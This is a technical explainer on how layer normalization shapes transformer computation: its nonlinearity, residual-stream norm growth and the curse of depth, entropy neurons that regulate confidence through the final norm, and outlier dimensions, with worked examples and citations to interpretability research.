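LayerNorm gives both the best result and the worst. The best result is surprising because normalizing the output of attention discards its length, which seems to hold the count. But the softmax has already distorted the count by dividing by the total attention weight, which grows with every space. LayerNorm cancels that denominator, just as the hash cancels the 7 and the 9, and divides by the vector's length instead, which grows more slowly. If the spaces together contribute a tenth as much as the rest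 of the vector, at right angles to it, they increase the softmax denominator by 10 percent but the vector's length by only 0.5 percent. The model can therefore spread the counts further apart before the distortion causes a rounding error, and it needs less magnification to read them.

The gain supplies part of the magnification. Without it, a single output vector has to supply the whole factor. Normalizing before attention fails because it fixes the lengths of the vectors, which limits how far apart the attention scores can be. Beyond a certain L, the head can therefore no longer keep the counts evenly spaced.

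### Normalization as the only nonlinear step

The constructions so far combine LayerNorm with attention, and most also use MLP layers. But LayerNorm's division by the length can also replace an MLP's nonlinear function, as a two-dimensional example shows.

**Stretching** turns a number into something close to its sign. If the first coordinate is x multiplied by 10 and the second is 1, normalizing turns the first into 10x/√(100x² + 1). This is 0.995 when x is 1 and 0.98 when x is 0.5, and negating x flips the sign of the result. The curve has the S-shape of a traditional neural activation function.

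**Folding** maps opposite extremes to the same point. For example, suppose we add 2 to the first coordinate of each point on a circle of radius 1, then normalize the result to length 1. The rightmost point (1, 0) moves to (3, 0) and returns to (1, 0). The leftmost point (−1, 0) also ends at (1, 0), while the top point (0, 1) moves to (2, 1) and ends at (0.89, 0.45). This is similar to an absolute value, which maps −1 and 1 to the same number but keeps 0 separate.

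Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a fold to solve XOR in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*. In XOR, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other, so no linear classifier can separate the two classes.

1. Rotate the points by 45 degrees. The first class moves to (0, 0) and (0, 1.41), the second to (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71).
2. Set every second coordinate to 0.5. The first class is now at (0, 0.5), the second at (−0.71, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.5).
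3. Normalize to length 1. The first class goes to (0, 1), the second to (−0.82, 0.58) and (0.82, 0.58).
4. Read the second coordinate. It is 1 for the first class and 0.58 for the second, so any threshold in between separates them.

Repeating this trick gives a general theorem. Ni and colleagues put all the data points on a line, choose two with the same label, and shift the points so that those two are equally far from the centre on opposite sides. Normalization then puts the two at the same height on a circle, and keeping only the height merges them. Each round reduces the number of distinct points by at least one. A network of linear layers and LayerNorms, only three neurons wide, can therefore classify any m examples with any labels if its depth can grow in proportion to m. For a realistic dataset that network would be very deep, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle.

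Their experiments show that trained networks can use some of this capacity. They assigned random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, so that a network could only memorize them. The best linear classifier fitted 18.5 percent of the labels, while a network of linear layers and LayerNorms, 256 neurons wide, fitted 55.9 percent. Batch normalization, which is linear after training, did not improve on the linear classifier.

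Dividing the neurons into groups and normalizing each group separately had a much larger effect. With 32 groups of eight neurons, an eight-layer network fitted every random label. On the true labels, an image network without activation functions classified 63 percent of test images correctly with LayerNorm and 87 percent with 16 separately normalized groups. *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (2025) explains the difference. One LayerNorm is a single nonlinear unit, however wide it is. A shallow network with only one can't approximate cos(πx), because its error is at least 1 somewhere, which is no better than always outputting zero. Several small LayerNorms side by side can approximate any continuous function.

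Standard transformers normalize all dimensions together, so each LayerNorm performs one division per token. GPT-2 XL performs 97 of these divisions per token, while its MLP layers have 307,200 neurons. Even if the model used every division to compute something, it would have far more nonlinear units in its MLP layers.

### Hand-built weights and trained ones

The amplifier, the hash and the fold all need a norm that acts on a few isolated numbers. Chiang and Cholak erase the rest of the vector, Merrill and Sabharwal remove it with a projection, and Ni and colleagues apply the norm to three neurons or to small groups. In a language model, the norm acts on the whole residual stream, most of which is unrelated to those numbers.

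Unrelated content can undo a fold almost completely. In the example above, the extremes at (3, 0) and (1, 0) both ended at 1. Suppose the vector also contains unrelated content of length 10 at right angles to both coordinates. The two scales are now proportional to √109 and √101, which are nearly equal, so the first coordinates become 0.29 and 0.10. Their ratio is still close to the three to one that division by a constant would give. The near-linear view and the expressivity results are therefore compatible, because LayerNorm is strongly nonlinear when the signal makes up most of the vector, and this nonlinearity weakens as the signal's share shrinks. A trained model could use LayerNorm in these ways only where a component's output is comparable in size to everything else in the stream, or where earlier layers have removed most of that other content.

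Training may not find weights that solve a task, even when they exist. Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that solve PARITY, but they report that transformers fail to learn it in practice. Transformers they trained on an easier task, deciding whether a string starts with a 1, could also fail on strings longer than those in training. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length helped, because it counteracts the dilution inside the attention layer, and this fix doesn't rely on LayerNorm. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise caution that their constructions don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate tokens effectively.

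Shaffy and colleagues trained their counting model with a cap on the length of every parameter vector and recorded the largest L at which it still counted correctly. For every cap of 100 or more, models trained with LayerNorm and a learned gain after attention reached an L at least ten times as large as those without a norm or without a gain. Training can therefore achieve some of the theoretical advantage, at least in a model with one head and no residual stream. But at a cap of 3,000, the trained models reached an L of 10,000, while hand-chosen weights under the same cap are guaranteed to reach 86,535.

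For full language models, the evidence is indirect. Baroni and colleagues successfully removed the division from GPT-2 by fine-tuning, so the model probably does not depend heavily on computations that only LayerNorm can perform. The original model may still have used the division to compute something, because fine-tuning could have moved that computation into the MLP layers.

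## How division by a growing norm shrinks what earlier layers wrote

On the third view of LayerNorm, trained models use the division. The most general version of this view applies to every token and every layer. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream usually gets longer with depth, and each layer reads it divided by a scale roughly proportional to its length. A vector that an early layer wrote stays in the stream, but it makes up less and less of what later layers read. For example, if a head writes a vector of length 10 when the stream has length 100, that vector is about a tenth of the next layer's input, and it falls to about a fortieth of a later layer's input once the stream has grown to length 400.

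### How fast the stream grows

In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL and measured the norm of the residual stream at each of its 48 layers, counting an attention layer and the MLP layer after it as one. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5 percent per layer. Over those 36 layers it grew by a factor of 4.9, so by layer 41, what layer 5 wrote is about a fifth of its original size relative to the stream.

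Most of the other models they tested also had long stretches of near-exponential growth. GPT-2 Small grew even faster than exponentially, while in some of EleutherAI's models the norm fell in places. They left the first token out of their averages because its norm follows a very different curve.

Gupta and colleagues measured vector lengths before and after normalization on a million tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives their averages over all layers for the normalization step before attention. The last column gives the approximate scale, calculated by dividing the length before normalization by √d.

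| Model | Length before | Length after, with gain and bias | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 236.9 | 21.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 811.8 | 6.7 | 17.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 77.9 | 46.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-J 6B | 110.9 | 49.4 | 1.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 216.0 | 79.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3 | 26.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.1 | 29.5 | 0.2 |

In the two Llama models the scale is below 1, so dividing by it makes the vector longer. Early writes are still diluted as the stream grows, because dilution depends only on the factor by which the stream's length increases between layers. If the length doubles, an old write's share halves, regardless of the starting length.

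### Overwriting, or just accumulation

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that growth lets the model get rid of old information. A layer could delete a vector v exactly by writing −v, but it reads only the normalized stream, which doesn't preserve v's original length. Suppose the stream contains a feature of size 10 and the scale is usually 5. The layer reads 10/5 = 2, and a weight of −5 then produces the −10 that cancels the feature. If the scale is 6 for some token, the layer reads 1.67 and writes −8.3, leaving 1.7 behind. Writing new features 4.5 percent larger at every layer avoids this problem, because the old ones fade relative to the new whatever the scale is.

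The exceptions fit this account fairly well. The first token can't attend to any other, so its stream is almost the same in every text and the model could learn its exact scale. That would make cancelling easy, and the growth curve does look different at the first token. The falling lengths in the EleutherAI models fit less well, since they suggest that some models can cancel old content on ordinary tokens too. Heimersheim and Turner describe their explanation for the stream's growth as a guess.

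However, the stream can grow even if growth serves no purpose. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that adding a vector at right angles to the stream always lengthens it, and adding one that partly points the same way lengthens it more. Only writes that consistently oppose the stream would keep it from growing. Partial alignment is likely because every layer computes its output from the stream.

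Equal writes would lengthen the stream too slowly to explain the measurements, though. If each of GPT-2 XL's 96 writes were as long as the embedding and at right angles to everything before it, the stream would grow only 2.7-fold between layers 5 and 41, but the measured growth is 4.9-fold. A model with random weights behaves much like the equal-write case. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) shows that variance in such a model rises linearly with depth, so the length rises with the square root of depth. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that training replaced this linear pattern with exponential growth within 6.3 billion tokens.

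How much a layer's write lengthens the stream depends on how closely the two are aligned. To lengthen the stream by 4.5 percent, a layer must write a vector 30 percent as long as the stream if it is at right angles to it, but only 4.5 percent as long if it points the same way. Heimersheim and Turner compared the actual sizes of GPT-2 XL's writes with the stream's growth. Writes of those sizes would produce far too little growth if they were uncorrelated with the stream and far too much if they were perfectly aligned with it, so the real writes must be partly aligned.

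Training also makes later layers write larger outputs. Every layer of GPT-2 XL receives an input of similar length, but the outputs grow about as fast as the residual stream, except that attention outputs seem to fall behind after about layer 30. Heimersheim and Turner found that the matrices that carry information through the attention heads grow at nearly the same rate. They also fed normalized random vectors into the MLP layers, and between layers 30 and 43 the outputs grew at the same rate as those from real inputs. The growth is therefore at least partly built into the weights. The test is rough, because the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real inputs do and produced much larger outputs.

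Larger late weights may not be evidence of deliberate overwriting, even though weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages them. Many training setups exempt the gain from that penalty, so a model can enlarge its writes by enlarging the gain. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers this the likely source of the large outputs it observed. It also gives a simpler reason for them: a layer has to write a vector about as long as the stream to replace what is there. If each layer writes a fixed fraction of the current length just to have some effect, the stream grows exponentially whether or not fading old content is useful. The measurements so far don't separate this explanation from Heimersheim and Turner's.

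### Late layers that change little

When the stream is longer, later layers have to write larger vectors to achieve the same effect. A write of length 30 at right angles to a stream of length 100 turns it by 17 degrees. If the stream is 4.9 times as long, the same write turns it by 3.5 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge add that the layer can't adjust its writes to each token's stream length, because normalization has removed that length from its input. At best it can learn a write size that suits the average token.

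In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that this wastes much of a model's depth. They removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models without retraining and tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing an early layer lowered scores sharply, but for many layers beyond the 18th, removal made almost no difference. In DeepSeek 7B, each layer from about that depth on turned the residual stream by less than 36 degrees, and layers in the last third of Llama 2 13B barely turned it at all. To isolate the effect of the norm, they trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalized. The nearly redundant layers were the late ones in the pre-norm model and the early ones in the post-norm model.

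Their theoretical explanation starts from the derivative of a layer. For y = x + F(LayerNorm(x)), the derivative is the identity matrix plus a term containing LayerNorm's derivative, which is proportional to 1/σ. As σ grows, the second term shrinks and the layer approaches the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. This holds only if F doesn't grow in proportion to σ. If every layer adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and 30 percent as long, each layer turns the stream by about 17 degrees, even though the stream grows exponentially with depth.

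The proof that deep layers become identity maps also assumes that the variance grows exponentially, but Sun and colleagues' own formula multiplies the variance at each layer by about 1 + 1/σ. Each layer therefore adds about σ to the variance σ², which raises σ by about one half, so the length grows linearly with depth. The removal experiments are better evidence than the theorem. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports them with its finding that deeper pre-norm models had higher variance at the last layer and made less use of their layers.

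A late layer that changes little may still be useful, for example by making small corrections to a nearly finished prediction. Figliolia and Millidge acknowledge this possibility, though they think the architecture also limits how much late layers change.

### Attempts to slow the dilution

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of the norms in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. Layer 16 therefore receives an input vector a quarter of its usual length, which tends to reduce both the size of what the layer adds to the residual stream and the norm of the stream itself. In their 130-million-parameter model, scaling reduced the variance after the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. It lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in one with a billion parameters. In a model with seven billion parameters trained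 on 20 billion tokens, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

These are large improvements for a change that doesn't let the model compute anything new. The learned gain comes right after the division, so an ordinary model could learn the factor 1/√ℓ, and a modified one could undo it. The benefit must come from how training proceeds. Starting with smaller output weights, a common practice, gives part of the same benefit. In a model with 250 million parameters, it lowered perplexity from 21.92 to 20.98, while LayerNorm Scaling lowered it to 20.35. Combining the two was worse than using LayerNorm Scaling alone.

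LayerNorm Scaling did less well when Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested it independently in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*. They trained models on 200 and 400 billion tokens, at least ten times as many as Sun and colleagues used. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in the model with 360 million parameters but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 in the model with 1.7 billion. It also did not make the late layers more useful. When they read predictions from the intermediate layers, the model with LayerNorm Scaling reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer than the ordinary model.

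Starting with a shallow model and repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers during training did help. The loss stayed at 1.96, but accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 13.75 to 18.59 percent, and accuracy on a variable-tracking task kept improving up to the last layer. This model normalized in the same places as the ordinary one, so pre-norm can't be the only reason late layers contribute so little.

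Kim and colleagues studied a different fix, Peri-LN, which the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 already used. It normalizes each layer's output as well as its input:

x ← x + Norm(F(Norm(x)))

The second norm's gain then mainly determines the length of each write, and if that gain stays constant, the variance grows only linearly with depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves related upper bounds for trained models. With Peri-LN, the average size of the stream's entries grows at most linearly, while the bound for pre-norm with weight decay is exponential. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Peri-LN lowered the loss from 3.43 to 3.34 with 400 million parameters and from 3.20 to 3.11 with 3.2 billion, and successive layers' vectors were less alike. But training was also much steadier, with fewer sudden jumps in the gradient, so the lower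 loss may have little to do with dilution.

Even linear growth in variance dilutes old writes. Figliolia and Millidge went further and stored the stream's length separately from its direction. Their layers add only vectors at right angles to the stream, scaled relative to its current length. They trained pairs of models with 18 to 40 layers and the same number of parameters. The new design had a lower loss at every depth, with the largest advantage in the deepest model. The total angle its layers turned the stream kept rising in proportion to depth, whereas in standard models it levelled off. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaced the fixed sum of earlier outputs with an attention-weighted one, so a late layer can give an early write more weight. In a 48-billion-parameter model, this made the size of the layers' outputs more even across depth and improved results on every task evaluated.

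*LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, compared several older designs at up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm kept improving up to 256. Slowing the growth of the residual stream is evidently not enough to make a very deep model work well.

### Growth makes some writes easier to linearize

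The dilution that weakens early writes also makes the near-linear view more accurate for them. A write a tenth as long as the stream, and at right angles to it, raises the scale by 0.5 percent. If the stream then grows 4.9-fold, the same write is 2 percent of the stream's length and raises the scale by 0.02 percent. Freezing a late scale while removing an early write therefore causes very little error, as long as the removal doesn't change what the layers in between write. A late layer's own writes don't get this benefit if they have grown along with the stream, as most have in GPT-2 XL.

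Dilution alone also does not require a nonlinear step. If every token's stream grew by the same factor at each layer, dividing by one constant per layer would shrink old writes just as much. Early writes can therefore still fade in Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 models, which divide by constants. LayerNorm's division has an effect that a constant can't reproduce only when the scale differs between tokens at the same layer.

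## Neurons that set output confidence through the final norm

The confidence neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer, which have counterparts in many other language models, change the final norm's scale by different amounts for different tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) named them entropy neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is the average of −ln p, weighted by each token's probability p, so it is zero when one token gets all the probability. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how the neurons work and tested the explanation in seven models.

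### How one neuron shrinks every logit

1. The neuron activates, and the MLP layer adds the neuron's output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream.
2. The unembedding matrix maps this vector almost to zero, so the vector has hardly any direct effect on the logits.
3. The vector is long and roughly at right angles to the content that does determine the logits, so the stream gets longer and the final scale rises.
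4. Dividing by the larger scale shrinks that content, and every logit with it, by the same factor.
5. The gaps between the logits narrow, so the softmax produces more even probabilities. The tokens stay in the same order.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, and the neuron adds a vector at right angles to the centred stream and 0.75 times as long. The stream's length grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25, so the final norm scales every logit by 0.8.

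| Token | Logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 → 3.2 | 86.7% → 80.5% | 0.14 → 0.22 |
| B | 2 → 1.6 | 11.7% → 16.2% | 2.14 → 1.82 |
| C | 0 → 0 | 1.6% → 3.3% | 4.14 → 3.42 |

The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.58 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and A is still the most likely token.

A single neuron could not shrink every logit by the same proportion without the norm's division. Lowering every logit by a fifth directly would require subtracting a fifth of the content that determines the logits. That content differs for every token, but a neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector. With the division, the same vector works for any content. In models with LayerNorm, the bias adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division, so the shrinking is not perfectly uniform and two nearly tied tokens can swap places.

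The added vector has to be long because a small write at right angles to the stream barely changes the scale. A write a tenth as long as the stream raises it by only 0.5 percent. The scale is much more sensitive if the stream already has a large component in the neuron's direction. The stream in the example now has a component of 0.75 in that direction, so adding another 0.1 raises the scale by 5 percent and removing 0.1 lowers it by 4.6 percent. In that situation, neurons can make the model either more or less confident.

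### How researchers found them

These neurons first drew attention because they had large weights but appeared useless. Weight decay discourages large weights, so a neuron that has them should be doing something valuable. Gurnee and colleagues therefore examined the neurons with the largest weights in a GPT-2 Medium model. Most were fairly uninteresting, but the one that ranked 15th, in the last layer, had less effect on the differences between logits than any other neuron in the model. A last-layer neuron can affect only the logits, so the obvious remaining possibility was that it acted through the final norm.

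They tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and comparing the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The final scale and the entropy rose steeply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron in the previous layer whose output vector points in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.886). Raising its activation lowered the scale and the entropy. GPT-2 Small contains an even more pronounced pair.

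Forcing a neuron to an unusual value doesn't show what it does on ordinary text, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy in some cases. This could happen when the residual stream already has a component opposite to the neuron's output direction, because increasing the activation would first cancel that component, shortening the stream, and only then lengthen it.

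Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with a long output vector and a low logit variance. Logit variance is the variance, over the whole vocabulary, of the cosine between a neuron's output vector and each token's row of the unembedding matrix. A neuron with low logit variance shifts all logits by roughly the same amount. This has almost no effect on the probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. They selected six of the layer's 3,072 neurons.

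### The directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix shrinks vectors in some directions of the stream almost to zero, even though it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 and so has room to preserve every direction. Stolfo and colleagues found this by computing the matrix's singular value decomposition, which splits the stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. Sorted from largest to smallest, the factors drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th. They call the last dozen or so directions an effective null space, because a vector of almost any length there leaves the logits nearly unchanged.

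The six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions. A random vector would have only about an eighth of its length in a 12-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream.

Researchers have not settled why training produces such a subspace. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, because a model that loses random activations during training benefits from storing information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The stretching factors were generally lower in the version with dropout, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, and the researchers don't rule out that entropy neurons also form without dropout.

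### The mediation test

The geometry suggests that entropy neurons work through the final scale, but it doesn't show how much of their effect depends on it. To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice on 25,600 tokens of web text, both times replacing its activation with its average.

- The first time, they let the final norm recompute its scale. The average size of the change in loss, counting increases and decreases alike, is the neuron's total effect.
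- The second time, they froze the scale at its original value. The average change that remains is the direct effect, which reaches the logits without any change in the scale.

The direct and total effects differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons.

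Part of this result follows from the selection, because neurons with a low logit variance must have a small direct effect. The finding is that their total effect is not small as well. Comparing all the neurons in the last layer avoids this selection problem. In both GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B, the neurons with the largest share of their output in the null space depended most on the final norm's scale.

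The contrast with the random neurons helps explain why the near-linear view has held up so well. Freezing the final scale still allows an accurate description of most last-layer neurons, but it misses nearly all of what the entropy neurons do. Stolfo and colleagues make this point about direct logit attribution, which freezes the scale by design.

### Which models have them

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in all seven models they tested, but how much the neurons depended on the norm varied. For the six models with a reported figure, the table gives the approximate share of the neurons' total effect that disappears when the scale is frozen.

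| Model | Norm | Share that works through the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | LayerNorm | 80% |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | RMSNorm | 30–40% |

Both types of norm appear at both levels, so the mechanism needs only the division, not mean subtraction. If anything, mean subtraction removes an option, since a neuron that wrote along the all-ones direction could raise RMSNorm's scale but not LayerNorm's. The cause of the variation is unknown, though Stolfo and colleagues suggest differences in architecture and training settings.

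Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, later extended the list to newer models on weaker evidence, identifying candidates in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia 1.4B. They chose neurons with low logit variance and a large share of their output in the null space. These neurons made up 0.7 to 1.5 of every thousand in the last layer. They dropped the requirement of large weights because it doesn't hold in every model. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that met the other two criteria had smaller output weights than the rest of the layer.

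This complicates the original account, in which long output vectors raise the norm. Neurons with small weights could still raise it if their activations are high or the stream is already long in their direction, but they could also have less effect on it. Tighidet and colleagues did not repeat the frozen-scale test, so how much these neurons change the final scale in Llama 3 or Mistral is still unknown.

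### What the neurons do on repeated text

On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small (number 2378 in the last layer) reduces the loss from confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average and compared the loss on individual tokens. Without the cap, the loss was slightly higher where the model's prediction was right and much lower where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. Similarly, in the three-token example, flattening the distribution raises the loss by 0.07 when A is right and lowers it by 0.73 when C is right.

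Such hedging is to be expected in repeated text, because a model that detects the repetition can assign a very high probability to the next token. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, specialize in continuing repeated text. When a token occurs for the second time, they attend to the token that followed it the first time and raise that token's score.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. They then capped individual neurons at their first-half averages. Capping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy in the second half, which was already low, by up to 70 percent. Capping two of the other neurons raised the entropy slightly, so not every entropy neuron makes the model less confident.

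The effect was smaller in natural text. On 1,000 web passages that contained a repeated run of six tokens, capping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20 percent. Another neuron, 2870, was strongly active only during the first few tokens of a repetition, when the repetition is least certain to continue. For instance, after "Mr. Smith" has appeared once, the next "Mr." may introduce someone else.

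To test whether induction heads drive these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues switched heads off by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Switching off the strongest induction head cut neuron 2378's average activation in the second half from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the next two alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the neuron close to its first-half level. Switching off comparable heads that don't perform induction had little effect.

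They also replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second half, which removes information about which token is being copied. The activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that a repetition is under way. The signal probably reaches it indirectly. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was not especially strong and often lowered the activation, while several later layers contributed strongly. Supplying the average output during the first half, where nothing repeats, did not activate the neurons much, which suggests that they need some other input, and this part of the circuit is still unmapped.

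Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons also make models less likely to copy false statements. Each prompt contains a false statement followed by an unfinished sentence about the same fact, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 originally completed this prompt with "English". After they ablated its 12 entropy neurons by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, the model answered "Japanese".

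Across five models, the ablation changed the source of the answer (the prompt, the model's stored knowledge or neither) in only 0.1 to 1 percent of cases. Ablating random sets of neurons usually changed fewer answers. This was true of at least 98 percent of random sets in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama 3 8B, 91 percent in Mistral 7B and 92.5 percent in Pythia 1.4B. Many of the changes started from answers that matched neither source. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2 percent of such answers became copies of the prompt, compared with 0.2 percent when random neurons were ablated. In Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia, answers from stored knowledge became copies no more often than with random neurons.

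The final scale can't explain these switches, at least in the two models that use RMSNorm. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's highest-scoring token, and dividing all logits by the same number never changes which one is highest. The switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits or, in the models with LayerNorm, partly from the bias. The mechanism predicts the low rate of change, but the experiment provides little evidence about how entropy neurons use the norm.

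### How large the effect is

Entropy neurons change a model's confidence far more than its average loss. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium together, the entropy fell by more than 3 percent and the loss changed by 0.1 percent. The same ablation changed neither in the version of the model that divides by constants.

A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often its predictions come true, should show a gap like this. Suppose the original probabilities in the three-token example are exactly right, so that A comes next 86.7 percent of the time. Flattening the distribution then raises the entropy by 32 percent but the average loss by only 3 percent, from 0.441 to 0.456, because the lower loss when B or C comes next nearly cancels the higher loss when A does. When a model's confidence is about right, a small change in either direction barely affects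 the average loss. This cancellation doesn't occur in the total effects that Stolfo and colleagues measured, because they ignore the sign of each change.

These neurons can therefore have a small effect on average but a large effect on some tokens, as in the repeated passages. Because the average effect is small, a model could lose these neurons without a noticeable drop in overall performance.

Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. Some entropy neurons lower the entropy and others raise it, so selecting neurons by their weights alone may pick a different mix in each model.

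Models can also regulate confidence without the norm. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. The less certain this model is, the closer its output is to the token frequencies in its training data, and these neurons directly move the output toward or away from those frequencies. Ablating them shifted the output relative to the token frequencies about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect on this measure than token frequency neurons.

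Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why training a language model to follow instructions often leaves it overconfident. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each version, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and picked the ten with the lowest logit variance. The two versions of each model shared most of these neurons, and the shared ones had a very similar ratio of weight size to logit variance (on a log scale), so they concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

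The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion because it covers the neurons' weights but not how active they are. Earlier layers could activate the same neurons more strongly after instruction training. Selecting neurons by their large weights could also miss the relevant ones in Llama 3.1 8B, given what Tighidet and colleagues found in its predecessor. Measuring the final norm's scale token by token in both versions would be a more direct test.

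## Outlier dimensions that shrink all the others

An outlier dimension, or residual sink, is a fixed coordinate of the residual stream that is many times larger than the typical coordinate, regardless of the text. Outlier dimensions may raise the scale of every norm in a model for nearly every token, whereas an entropy neuron raises the scale of the final norm for some tokens.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that trained models can depend heavily on such coordinates. They studied BERT and its relatives, which fill in masked words and mostly use the post-norm layout. In RoBERTa, one of these models, they set the gain and bias of a single outlier coordinate to zero in all 12 layers. Changing these 24 numbers raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Zeroing both of the model's outlier coordinates raised it to 7.85, while zeroing two random coordinates raised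 it only to 2.00.

A year later, outliers proved an obstacle to storing activations as 8-bit integers. One very large value makes the rounding steps coarse, so the small values lose most of their precision. *LLM.int8()* (2022) counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6 percent of the token positions. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause and found that outliers emerged in models with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm and even with an RMSNorm that had no learned gain.

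Recent models still have outlier dimensions. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found them in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-OSS has no spike tokens (tokens, usually the first, with extreme values in a few coordinates), so outlier dimensions can occur without spike tokens.

### How one large coordinate can shrink the rest

Qiu and colleagues propose that models use outlier dimensions to control the scale. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1 except for one of size 200. The scale of RMSNorm is then

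√((200² + 4,095) / 4,096) = 3.28

The ordinary coordinates therefore come out at 0.30 instead of 1. The outlier comes out at 61, which could dominate the next layer's other inputs. But if its gain is 0.004, it shrinks to 0.24, and its main effect is that all the other coordinates are smaller.

| Size of the outlier | Scale | Other coordinates after the norm | Outlier after a gain of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
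| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.86 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 3.28 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 6.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In one of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, most gains stayed close to 1, but the gain of the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004.

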